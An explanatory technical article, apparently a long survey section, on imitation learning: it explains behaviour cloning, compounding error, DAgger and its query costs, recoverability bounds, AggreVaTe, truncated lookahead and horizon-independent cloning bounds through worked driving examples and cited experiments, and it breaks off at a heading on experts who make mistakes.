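# Rollout length and expert query cost in imitation learning

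## Rollouts, query chunks and what an expert costs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, usually because nobody can write down a reward or a set of rules that captures the task well. Engineers use it to teach cars to steer, robot arms to handle objects and small language models to write like larger ones. The expert may be a person, a slow planning algorithm or another trained model. Whoever runs the training decides how long the learner acts by itself before the expert comes in, and how much guidance the expert then provides. These choices determine much of the cost and affect how well the trained program handles situations the expert would never have got into alone.

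### The terms, in a driving example

For example, a program might learn to steer a car around a track from camera images. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position, its speed and what lies ahead. An *action* is what the driver does in that state, here a steering angle. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *learner* is the policy in training, and the *expert* is the driver whose choices it should match. The task sets the *task horizon*, written H, which is the number of steps in one full episode.

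In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained such a policy on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a person supplying the correct joystick positions. One lap gave about 1,000 data points, so H was about 1,000. The controller updated its steering five times a second, so a lap took about 200 seconds.

A *rollout* is a run of a policy through the task. The *learner rollout length*, r, is the number of steps the learner acts on its own before the rollout stops or the expert takes over. A *query* is one request to the expert, and a *label* is one expert action for one state. The *query chunk length*, k, is the number of consecutive steps the expert supplies per query. For example, if the learner drives for 50 steps and drifts towards the verge, and the expert then takes the wheel for 20 steps, r is 50, k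 is 20, and the one query has returned 20 labels.

These are different lengths, but the literature often calls both the rollout. In work on structured prediction, where a program builds an output piece by piece, the "rollin" policy produces the first part of a trajectory and the "rollout" policy completes it after a deviation. *Learning to Search for Dependencies* (2015) describes DAgger, the main algorithm of this section, as rolling in with the learner and rolling out with the reference policy, so "rollout" there means the expert's part. The documentation of imitation, a software library that implements DAgger, uses "rollout" for the data-collection run, in which the learner does much of the acting. A recommendation to "use shorter rollouts" can therefore mean a smaller r or a smaller k, and the two changes save different things. "Chunk" is also ambiguous, because roboticists use "action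 chunk" for several actions that a policy outputs at once, with no expert involved.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The expert drives whole laps, the engineer records each state and the expert's action, and a supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The learner never drives during training, so r is zero and the expert supplies each episode from start to finish. Labelling takes the expert little extra effort, because the labels are just the actions the expert takes while driving.

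The weakness is that the training states come from the expert. An expert who keeps to the middle of the road gives no example of steering back from the edge. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) calls the states that a reference policy produces "unrealistically good". Once the learner drives, its small mistakes take it into other states. The difference between the training states and the states the learner reaches is called *distribution shift*.

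Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε = 0.01 at each step, and the task lasts 100 steps. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. In the other runs, the number of wrong steps depends on what happens after an error. If the car is back on course at the next step, the average over all runs is 100 × 0.01 = 1 wrong step.

Now suppose that the learner never recovers, so that every step from the first error onwards is wrong. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set out the sum. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding over all t gives

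expected wrong steps = H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^H) / ε,

which for ε = 0.01 and H = 100 comes to about 37. (The two 37s agree because the error rate here happens to equal 1/H.) The same formula gives very different results for shorter and longer tasks:

| Task horizon H | Chance of no error | Wrong steps with instant recovery | Wrong steps with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
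| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 10 | 901 |

This is *compounding error*. Increasing the length from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the unrecovered loss by about 70, close to the 100 that quadratic growth would give. After that, the loss flattens out only because an episode cannot contain more than H wrong steps. The same quadratic growth appears in the error bounds in the next section.

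"Never recovers" is a worst case, and most tasks fall between the two columns. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example due to Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the previous one, so a second mistake cancels the first. The formula for that example gives about 29 wrong steps at the same error rate and length. A car that tends to straighten itself would have even fewer.

More demonstrations do not necessarily help, because they repeat states that the learner already handles. On the kart track, Ross and colleagues found that behaviour cloning did not improve as they collected more laps, which all looked much alike. Nor did it improve with more data in Super Mario Bros., where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one, so it often got stuck there. Mistakes mattered much less in their third task, reading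 handwritten words letter by letter, because only one small part of the input, the previous predicted letter, depended on the learner's own choices. Cloning got 83.6% of characters right, and training on the learner's own predictions raised that only to 85.5%.

### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in response. The learner acts, and the expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches. The basic procedure is as follows.

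1. Have the expert drive, and train a first policy on those labels, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
2. Let the current policy drive complete episodes, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert, for each recorded state, which action was the right one there.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier ones and retrain the policy on the whole collection.
5. Go back to step 2 for as many rounds as the budget allows, then keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

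In these terms, DAgger sets r equal to H and k equal to 1. The expert labels each state with one action but does not take over from there, because the learner keeps steering the car. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. Keeping the old labels in step 4 also matters, because a policy fitted only to the latest round could lose what it had learnt about ordinary driving.

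A barely trained policy that drives whole laps may spend most of each lap in places that a better policy would never visit, and labels for those places soon lose their use. Ross and colleagues therefore allow a mixture in which, at each step of round i, the expert's action controls the car with probability β_i and the learner's action controls it otherwise. They typically set β to 1 in the first round, which makes that round a pure demonstration. After that, β either drops straight to zero or decays as p^(i−1) for some p below 1. With p = 0.5, the expert steers half the time in round 2 and about 6% of the time in round 5.

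The probability β determines only whether the expert or the learner drives the car; the expert labels every state in either case. According to its documentation, the `imitation` software saves the expert's action at every step, randomly decides each time whether to execute it, and by default lowers β linearly from round to round. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the original rule as a weighted average of the expert's and learner's actions, which for steering would mean an angle between the two, but the proofs in the original paper treat it as a random choice between them.

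Because the draw happens at every step, β also shortens the learner's rollouts. The learner acts for an average of 1/β steps at a time, which is 2 steps at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1. Even at β = 0.01, the learner controls every step in only about 37% of 100-step episodes. In the Mario experiment, which had 20 rounds of 5,000 labels each, the slow schedule with p = 0.9 still left β at about 0.14 in the last round, so the learner was acting for about 7 steps at a time. That probably explains why the policy was still improving when the experiment stopped. With the faster schedule, p = 0.5, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. He travelled only slightly less, 2,980 units, when β dropped to zero after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the early rounds of this abrupt schedule produced many near-identical labels of Mario stuck in one spot,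 whereas occasional expert actions under the gradual schedule got him moving again.

The kart track experiment used the abrupt schedule, with one lap of about 1,000 labels per round. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

More recently, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested the source of the labels separately from their number, using 511 test scenes in which a robot retrieves objects from clutter. With 26,373 labels on states that the expert reached, the policy succeeded 66.7% of the time. The same number of labels on states that the learner reached gave 87.8%. Raising the expert-state data to 111,555 labels, more than four times as many, brought success to only 78.8%, still below the smaller learner-state set. Three rounds of DAgger with the same total reached 90.7%. The count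 of 26,373 may understate what the learner-state data required, because a learner must be trained before it can reach those states, and the count probably leaves that training out. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round. The second and third added 2.0 and 1.7 percentage points, and the confidence interval of each included zero.

### Four costs

The original DAgger has the expert label every state the learner visits. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this effective but query-inefficient, and *When and What to Teach* (2026), which concerns programs that operate websites, notes that DAgger assumes unrestricted access to the expert. Expert queries can be expensive in four separate ways, and the dominant one determines which length to shorten.

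The most visible demand on the expert is the time each label takes. A person needs a few seconds to judge a state and give an action. In combinatorial optimisation, the expert is often a solver working on a hard scheduling or routing problem, and *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that frequent expert queries make standard DAgger computationally demanding there. Human labels can also suffer in quality. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note that the learner may visit states far from any the supervisor would visit, where it is hard to judge the correct action without taking the controls. Where label time dominates, the remedy is to ask for fewer labels, either with a smaller k or by querying only some states.

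Each query also has an overhead that does not depend on how many labels it returns. A supervisor has to stop other work, walk to the robot and work out what is happening. Someone who continues a half-written answer has to read the existing half first. In Hoque and colleagues' formula, one expert action takes one unit of time and each switch of control takes L units, with a switch at the start and end of every intervention. A supervisor who provides 20 labels by taking over 10 times for 2 actions each takes 20L + 20 units, compared with 4L + 20 for taking over twice for 10 actions each. With k labels per intervention, the time per label is 1 + 2L/k. If L = 10, that is 11 units at k = 2, 3 units at k = 10 and 1.2 units at k = 100, so most of the reduction comes by k = 10. When overhead dominates, k should therefore be increased.

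The two remedies can conflict. LazyDAgger keeps the expert in control for longer after each request, while SafeDAgger, an earlier method, switches control back and forth based on a classifier's prediction. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, LazyDAgger needed fewer switches than SafeDAgger but more expert actions. Which method places less burden on the supervisor therefore depends on L, so Hoque and colleagues report, for each experiment, the cutoff latency above which LazyDAgger does.

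Generating the rollouts also takes time, and in robotics it can take far longer than the labelling. In *ASkDAgger*, Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) timed an assembly task from a 45-minute video. A teacher took about 7 seconds to annotate the right action. Executing an action took about 25 seconds, model inference about 5, and resets and commands another 3, for a total of roughly 40. When the teacher only had to approve the robot's own plan, the teacher's time fell to 3.7 seconds and the total to about 37. Nearly halving the expert's effort thus saved less than a tenth of the total time. The timings come from one experiment in which each action is a whole skill, such as picking up a part, and Luijkx and colleagues warn that they depend heavily on the task and interface. A team with similar timings would gain little from sparing the expert. It would do better to cut r wherever the later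 steps of a rollout teach little, and to collect all the useful labels it can from the rollouts it generates. Generation also takes time with language models, because the learner has to produce its text before a teacher model can score it.

Finally, an unfinished policy can do harm while it acts. Ross and colleagues could let their kart fall off the track any number of times, because it reappeared in the middle of the track after each fall. A real car can't be reset this way. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. This harm rises with r, and faster than r when errors compound. At the 1% error rate from earlier, if the learner never recovers from an error within a rollout, one 100-step rollout contains about 37 wrong steps on average, while ten separate 10-step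 rollouts contain about 5 in total. But the expert or a simulator must then place the car at ten different points along the route, because a learner that always starts at the beginning would never practise anything beyond the first ten steps.

Shortening rollouts saves a larger share of the time per label when the query overhead is small. Suppose the learner acts for r steps, the expert takes over for k steps, and then the episode ends. Leaving harm aside, the total time is r times the length of a learner step, plus one query overhead, plus k times the time per expert label. As invented figures, let a learner step take 0.2 seconds, the overhead 30 seconds and an expert label 1 second. With r = 100 and k = 1, the total is 51 seconds for one label. Halving r reduces this to 41 seconds. Raising k to 10 instead reduces it to 6 seconds per label, although ten consecutive labels come from similar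 states and teach the learner less than ten scattered ones would. If the expert is a program that needs no time to take in the situation, the overhead disappears. At r = 100 and k = 1, a label then takes 21 seconds, 20 of them for the learner's steps, and cutting r to 10 reduces the total to 3 seconds. Harm is harder to convert into seconds. If one crash would cost more than the whole labelling budget, r has to be small regardless of these times.

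## What labelling the learner's own rollouts guarantees

The driver who never recovers from a mistake loses a number of steps that grows with the square of the task horizon, until the loss fills the episode. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit of the same form for behaviour cloning in general. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of an episode under the policy π. If the cloned policy disagrees with the expert π* at an average rate ε on the states that the expert visits, then

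J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε.

If the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same chance events, they pass through identical states until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Hε. A disagreement can lead to at most H wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most H²ε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this limit is 10. The driver who never recovers would average 4.9 wrong steps, roughly half the limit, because the first error tends to fall about halfway through. An episode cannot contain more than H wrong steps, so Rajaraman and colleagues write the limit as the smaller of H and H²ε. For a kart lap of 1,000 steps, the limit is therefore below 1,000 only if the cloned policy errs less than once in 1,000 steps.

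A small example reaches the limit exactly. Suppose a drive of 100 steps begins at a fork. The expert always takes the road, where steps cost nothing, while a wrong turn leads into a ditch where every step costs 1. A cloned policy turns into the ditch 10% of the time but otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Its average error rate over the expert's 100 states is 0.1/100 = 0.001, because it errs only at the fork. Its expected cost is 10% of 100, or 10, which equals H²ε. Ross and colleagues quote a formula of this kind from the 2010 paper, (1 − εH)J(π*) + H²ε, where the learner matches the expert with probability 1 − εH and otherwise incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

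The example limits what we can conclude from an error rate on demonstrations. It does not rule out better results from fitting the demonstrations differently. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under some conditions, learning from demonstrations alone can match the linear rates described below.

### One policy for every step

Behaviour cloning trains on one set of states and acts on another. Forward training, also from the 2010 paper, removes this difference by fitting a separate policy for each step. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the method for a car. The teacher labels the first decision, and the engineer trains policy 1 on those labels. Policy 1 then drives for one step before the teacher takes over, and the teacher's next action becomes a label for policy 2. Policies 1 and 2 drive the first two steps, the teacher's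 next action trains policy 3, and so on to the end of the episode.

Each policy is now used on the same distribution of states it was trained on. If policy 5 tends to drift left, policy 6 was trained on the expert's corrections to that drift. When the loss is the number of disagreements with the expert, H policies that each disagree at rate ε have an expected loss of Hε, which is 0.1 with the numbers above.

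This approach requires the engineer to train H policies in order, with no usable result until the last one is finished. Policy t needs rollouts with r = t − 1 and k = 1, so collecting one example for each of 1,000 policies takes 499,500 learner steps. At the kart's five steps a second, that is almost 28 hours of driving, and a hundred examples per policy would take about four months.

The 2010 paper's other algorithm, SMILe, avoids the separate policies. It starts with the expert in full control. Each round then shifts a little probability from the expert to a newly trained policy, so the result is a random mixture. Its guarantee requires on the order of H² log H rounds, which is millions for a kart lap.

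### How much one mistake costs

Forward training can still lose H²ε in the worst case, because one disagreement with the expert may add far more than one step's worth of loss. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) lets the learner at each step choose its own queries. Keeping the worst-case loss within a tolerated limit then requires an error rate at every step of no more than that limit divided by H². For 100 steps and a tolerated loss of 1, that rate is 1 in 10,000.

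Recoverability measures how far a given task is from this worst case. Let Q*_t(s, a) be the expected cost from step t to the end of the episode if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. Then

μ = the maximum, over all s, a and t, of Q*_t(s, a) − Q*_t(s, π*(s)).

This is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Foster and colleagues give the same definition with rewards in place of costs. When each step costs between 0 and 1, μ lies between 0 and H. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) interpret μ as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

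Ross and colleagues proved that if a policy disagrees with the expert at rate ε on the states that it reaches itself, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μHε.

The proof compares a series of drives in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. The expert drives the whole way when t = 0, and the learner does when t = H. The drives with t = 41 and t = 42 are identical through step 41. At step 42 the expert acts in the first and the learner in the second, and from step 43 the expert controls both. Their costs can differ only if the learner disagrees with the expert at step 42, and then by at most μ. Adding up all H differences gives at most μ times the expected number of disagreements, or μHε.

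The table applies the formula to invented roads at an error rate of 0.001.

| Road | μ | Limit at H = 100 | Limit at H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide road, 3 steps to straighten up | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Soft verge, 30 steps to get out | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Cliff edge, no way back | H | 10 | 1,000 |

On the cliff edge, μ = H, so the bound μHε becomes H²ε, the same as for behaviour cloning. At H = 1,000, this bound allows the loss of the entire episode.

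Swamy and colleagues use two small tasks to show two ways of reaching quadratic loss. In LOOP, the learner can enter a state for which it has no demonstrations and keep making errors there for the rest of the episode. In CLIFF, it cannot recover from a single mistake. Expert labels on the learner's states can teach it how to recover where recovery is possible, but they cannot undo a mistake in CLIFF. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) makes the same comparison with three tasks. Behaviour cloning can lose on the order of H²ε in all of them, even where the expert could recover in one step. DAgger's loss grows as Hε times the number of steps the expert needs to recover, and rises to H²ε where recovery is impossible. Rajaraman and colleagues likewise found that algorithms with access to an interactive expert cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

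Many tasks should avoid the worst case. Ross and colleagues note that μ stays bounded as H grows if the effects of an early mistake fade quickly under the expert's control. If 90% of the effect survives each step, for instance, their formula gives a μ of order 10, however long the task lasts. But μ is a maximum, so one cliff edge beside an otherwise wide road is enough to make it large. Ross and colleagues reduce this problem slightly by counting only states the learner has some chance of reaching.

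### DAgger as an online learning problem

The recoverability bound requires a policy that makes few errors on the states it visits itself. An engineer cannot collect those states beforehand, because retraining changes the policy and therefore the states it visits. DAgger treats this as an online learning problem, in which a learner repeatedly commits to a choice before seeing the loss.

1. In round i, DAgger runs the current policy π_i. The expert's labels on the states it reaches define a loss function, which gives any policy's rate of disagreement with the expert on those states.
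2. The loss of π_i under this function is its error rate on its own states.
3. After N rounds, take the single policy that would have had the lowest average loss over all N loss functions. Call its average loss ε_N. The *average regret* is how much higher the average loss of the policies DAgger actually ran was.
4. Retraining on all labels so far amounts to choosing the best policy in hindsight at each round, a method known as Follow-the-Leader. If the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the average regret shrinks roughly as 1/N.
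5. The policies' average error rate on their own states is therefore ε_N plus a shrinking amount. At least one of them does no worse than the average.
6. Putting that policy into the recoverability bound gives an extra cost of at most μHε_N plus μH times the average regret. After a number of rounds of order μH, ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret term is no larger than a constant.

For example, suppose three successive policies have error rates of 20%, 8% and 1.6% on their own states, an average of 9.9%. If the best single policy in hindsight averages 3% over the same three sets of states, the average regret is 6.9 percentage points. At least one of the three policies must have an error rate no higher than the 9.9% average. Ross and colleagues' guarantee covers the best policy in the series, or one drawn at random, but not necessarily the last. Bagnell, however, considers the last usually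 good enough in practice.

The guarantee depends heavily on ε_N, which *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) treats as a measure of how expressive the policy class is, since a larger class can only lower it. In Bagnell's version of the guarantee, either the supervised learning problem on the collected labels becomes too hard to solve, or some policy in the series matches the teacher with roughly Hε error. He reports a case where the policy class was too limited, in which a controller flew an aircraft between trees using only its current camera view. It performed nearly as well as a human pilot, but it would sometimes dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More rounds of DAgger cannot fix this, because the controller has no memory. Comparing the μHε bound with cloning's H²ε also needs care, because a policy may fit the expert's narrower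 range of states more easily than the wider range the learner reaches, which makes the ε in μHε larger.

The estimate of order μH rounds also assumes unlimited rollouts in each round. With a fixed number of rollouts per round, Ross and colleagues' basic guarantee needs on the order of μ²H² rounds, or about a million for a kart lap even if μ is 1. They expect a finer analysis to reduce this considerably. The theory also covers losses that an adversary changes from round to round, so ordinary training probably needs far fewer rounds.

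Mixing in the expert's actions delays the guarantee further. If the expert acts with probability β at each step, the rollouts visit different states from those the learner would reach alone, and the proof can relate the two only once β falls below 1/H. A Mario stage takes about 150 steps, so if β halves each round, the first 8 rounds contribute nothing to the guarantee. If β is instead multiplied by 0.9 each round, the first 48 rounds contribute nothing, and the experiment ran for only 20.

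Finally, the training method must be no-regret. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for settings such as linear predictors and kernel machines, although DAgger often works well without such results. Deep neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, so the theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply to them, though it can still serve as a guide.

Foster and colleagues state the bounds in numbers of trajectories. For a finite policy class Π that contains a deterministic expert, the classical analysis bounds cloning's loss at around H² log|Π|/n after n expert demonstrations, while DAgger's bound is around μH log|Π|/n after n labelled learner rollouts. With a million policies, H = 100, μ = 3 and a tolerated loss of 5, the formulas give about 28,000 demonstrations and 830 rollouts, ignoring constant factors. Each rollout here includes H labels, and the comparison changes if labels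 are counted individually.

### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in 2011 with linear models, which fit the theory better than the models in most later applications. In the kart experiment, the learner received the colours of a 25 × 19 pixel image and computed a steering angle by ridge regression, whose loss is strongly convex. Bagnell later reported that behaviour cloning averaged 3 to 4 falls a lap. SMILe fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, partly because its random mixture of policies sometimes picked a bad action.

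The kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of DAgger, whereas about 1,000 are required in theory at H = 1,000. Bagnell suggests reading H as the *effective* horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep affecting the drive. That horizon was probably a few seconds, because the game put fallen karts back on the track. The result is therefore weak evidence about tracks where a fall ends the race.

Mistakes had worse consequences in Super Mario Bros., because Mario could die. The expert was a planning algorithm that read the game's internal state and simulated the consequences of each move. The learner used four linear classifiers, one per button, with 27,152 yes-or-no features describing the recent screen images and Mario's condition. These features left out some of the information the planner used, so some disagreement was probably unavoidable. DAgger's best average distance was about 71% of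 a typical stage. Ross and colleagues also ran SEARN, an earlier method that mixes old and new policies, at ten mixing rates, and Mario travelled further with DAgger than with SEARN at any of them.

Ross and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation on a handwriting dataset of about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters. A classifier that ignored neighbouring letters got 82% of characters right. Cloning did slightly better, and DAgger made about an eighth fewer errors than cloning. In theory there is little reason to expect a larger gain, because words average about eight letters and the right label for a letter does not depend on earlier guesses, so μ is 1. With its best settings, SEARN did about as well as DAgger.

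### Asking the expert to finish the episode

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, whether it affects one step or the whole drive. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car driving near a cliff. Once the car is over the edge, the expert goes straight, which is easy to imitate. In a 100-step episode, a policy that drives off at the first step and then goes straight disagrees with the expert once, an error rate of 1%. A policy that stays on the road but makes five harmless wobbles has an error rate of 5%, so its loss under DAgger is higher.

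AggreVaTe (short for "aggregate values to imitate") instead trains on the costs of actions. In each rollout, the learner drives until a randomly chosen step t and takes an exploratory action there. The expert then drives to the end of the episode. The total cost from step t onwards is an estimate of Q*_t for that state and action. The engineer stores it with the earlier estimates and trains a policy on them to choose actions with a low expected cost. In later rounds, the new policy drives until step t, so the estimates come from states it reaches.

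With enough rounds, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most H times ε_class, the average excess cost per step of the best policy in the class. Because ε_class measures cost rather than disagreements with the expert, μ no longer appears in the bound. If the expert's own actions are always the cheapest, ε_class is at most μ times the corresponding error rate, and it is much lower when the mistakes add little cost.

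In exchange, each estimate takes a lot of expert time. In AggreVaTe, r is t − 1 and k is H − t, so r and k each average about half the episode. On a kart lap, the expert would drive for about 100 seconds to estimate the cost of one action in one state. In DAgger, the same lap yields 1,000 labels. To compare several actions, the engineer needs more drives or a model that generalises from one state to another. When AggreVaTe picks exploratory actions at random and fits costs by regression, Ross and Bagnell's bound on the learner's cost grows with the square root of the number of actions and shrinks only with the square root of the regression error. The expert would not need to drive if they could state the likely cost directly, which Ross and Bagnell allow.

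AggreVaTe also assumes that the learner can eventually do roughly what the expert does. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same goal, a short narrow one between cliffs and a long safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so that road has the lower estimated cost. AggreVaTe therefore sends the learner there even if no policy in the class can stay on the road, and the learner eventually falls off. SEARN avoids this error by letting the learner finish the episode, although Ross and Bagnell consider that impractical for many imitation problems. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) gives a lower bound which implies that methods like AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert often acts wrongly, because the estimated costs then include the expert's mistakes.

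### Stopping the lookahead early

To save time, the expert can drive for only k steps after the exploratory action, with the costs added up to that point. At k = 25 on the kart track, a continuation lasts 5 seconds instead of about 100. If the expert straightens the car within 3 steps and later costs no longer depend on the mistake, the shorter drive ranks the actions just as well. But if the action scraped a kerb and caused a tyre to fail 60 steps later, the 25-step estimate would miss the damage. This error is *bias*. Repeating the short drive and averaging the results would reduce random error but not bias, since every repetition would leave out the same later cost.

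Adding an estimate of the remaining cost at the cut-off can reduce the bias. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, analysed how long the lookahead must then be. Their method, THOR, uses a *cost-to-go oracle*, a function that estimates the future cost from any state. In their experiments, they learnt it from expert demonstrations. The learner acts for w steps, and training minimises the costs over those steps plus the oracle's estimate for the final state. The lookahead therefore takes simulator or learner time, but no expert time.

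If the oracle were perfect, w = 1 would be enough, because the estimate would already include every later consequence. If it carried no information, the learner would have to look ahead over the whole task, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. In between, suppose the oracle is wrong by η. It may then reverse two actions whose true costs are close, and a policy that looks only one step ahead, as AggreVaTe does, can repeat the mistake at every step. Sun and colleagues work with a discount factor γ, which makes a cost one step later count γ times as much. They construct a task where the one-step policy is worse than the optimal one by an amount of order ηγ/(1 − γ). For longer lookaheads they prove an upper limit of order ηγ^w/(1 − γ^w). At γ = 0.99, and leaving out constant factors, the formulas give:

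| Lookahead w | Loss relative to the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99η |
| 10 | 9.5η |
| 50 | 1.5η |
| 100 | 0.6η |

Most of the improvement comes within the first ten steps, and each further step makes a good policy harder to find. The result assumes that one policy can minimise the w-step cost from every state. This is a strong assumption, because the best action may depend on how many lookahead steps remain. On several continuous-control tasks, Sun and colleagues found that THOR learnt significantly better policies than a version of AggreVaTe with the same kind of imperfect oracle.

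Both methods also need a cost for each step, which DAgger does not. A simulator can count crashes and lost seconds, but many engineers turn to imitation because they cannot specify the cost of a bad action. They can use cost-based queries only if the expert can judge how badly an episode went as well as say what to do next.

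## Deciding whether demonstrations alone are enough

Interactive labels usually cost more than demonstrations, so an engineer first decides whether to buy any. The classical bounds favour buying them, because cloning's loss can grow as H² while DAgger's grows as μH, but Foster and colleagues showed that much of this gap comes from how the classical analysis counts errors. If the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert's policy (*realizability*) and the same policy is used at every step, cloning's loss can grow only linearly in H with demonstrations alone. The case for queries then depends on which of these conditions fail in a given project.

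### Scoring whole demonstrations

The result concerns cloning with the *log loss*. At each recorded state, this loss is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability the policy assigns to the expert's action. It is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training minimises the sum of the losses over all recorded steps. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so this selects the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same loss.

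Let R be the range of an episode's total cost, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon H affects this bound only through R. If each step costs between 0 and 1, R can be as large as H, and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If an episode either succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the episode's length doesn't affect the bound. In the earlier example with a million policies, the classical formulas gave about 28,000 demonstrations for cloning and 830 rollouts for DAgger. The new formula gives about 280 demonstrations, again without constant factors. The constants matter in practice, since the full formula gives about 2,800 demonstrations at δ = 5%.

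H drops out because the following calculation does not use the length of a drive. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert at some point on 10% of drives. It matches one random demonstration with probability 0.9, and all of 160 demonstrations with a probability of about 1 in 20 million. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them matches all 160 is below 5%. A policy that fits every demonstration therefore probably departs from the expert on fewer than 10% of drives, and each of those drives adds at most R to the cost.

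The classical analysis instead bounds the average error rate per step at around log|Π|/n, then multiplies by H to bound the chance of an error somewhere in the drive. The rate per step can be that high if a policy errs throughout a few drives, and multiplying by H is necessary if the policy errs once in each of many drives. A policy that fits every demonstration cannot do both, so the classical bound for it is too large by a factor of H.

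This argument still holds under distribution shift. As in the proof of the classical bound, the learner's and the expert's drives are identical until the first disagreement, so the chance that a drive contains any disagreement is the same whoever is driving.

If every candidate is deterministic and training finds a perfect fit, counting errors gives the same rate as log loss. Log loss is more robust when the optimiser stops slightly short of the best fit, because the added loss can be proportional to RH under error counting, but only to R under log loss.

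The bound can still depend on the horizon through log|Π|. If an engineer trains a separate policy for each of 100 steps, with a million candidates at each step, log|Π| is 100 times as large as for one shared policy, and the bound again grows as H². DAgger then has an advantage, because its bound for such classes has μ in place of R. Most current systems share one network across all steps, so this is uncommon.

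### What queries cannot improve

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1. After n episodes, every learning algorithm has an expected loss of at least a constant times H/n for some choice of expert and costs. This holds even for algorithms that query the expert on their own rollouts, and even if they are given the exact effect of each action on the state. No interactive method can therefore beat log-loss cloning on every problem of this kind. The bound is on the number of episodes, so it does not rule out an interactive learner that needs fewer labels.

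Queries can still help a lot on some problems. For example, a driver might pick a lane in a complicated, unpredictable way, then always merge into the exit lane by the same simple rule. A cloned policy has to learn how the driver picks lanes, while a DAgger learner can pick any lane and learn only the merge. In Foster and colleagues' two-step version of this problem, the number of episodes cloning needs grows with the complexity of the first choice, while the number DAgger needs does not. In another example, one state would reveal which policy the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits that state needs only a few episodes, but neither cloning nor ordinary DAgger uses it. Foster and colleagues call these constructions "somewhat contrived" and do not show how often real tasks resemble them.

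Demonstrations also become less informative when the expert is stochastic. The error then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed again grows as H². This lower bound also applies to interactive methods, so a stochastic expert is not in itself a reason to query the expert during training.

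### Longer episodes in practice

Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by cloning trained neural network experts in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks, and in the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's score comparable. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so realizability held. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the learner's gap to the expert hardly depended on the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly with longer episodes in Beamrider. They suggest that longer demonstrations helped because they contain more labelled states.

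The horizon mattered more in two other tasks. The gap grew slightly with the horizon in a simple driving game, and more clearly when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. A plausible explanation is that longer bracket sequences require a more complex policy, which makes log|Π| larger. Foster and colleagues support this by showing that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights rose with the length. That measure is only a rough proxy for the complexity of a policy class, so the explanation is not established. The experiments also did not compare cloning with DAgger, so they don't show whether expert queries would have reduced the error enough to be worthwhile.

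### Experts who make mistakes

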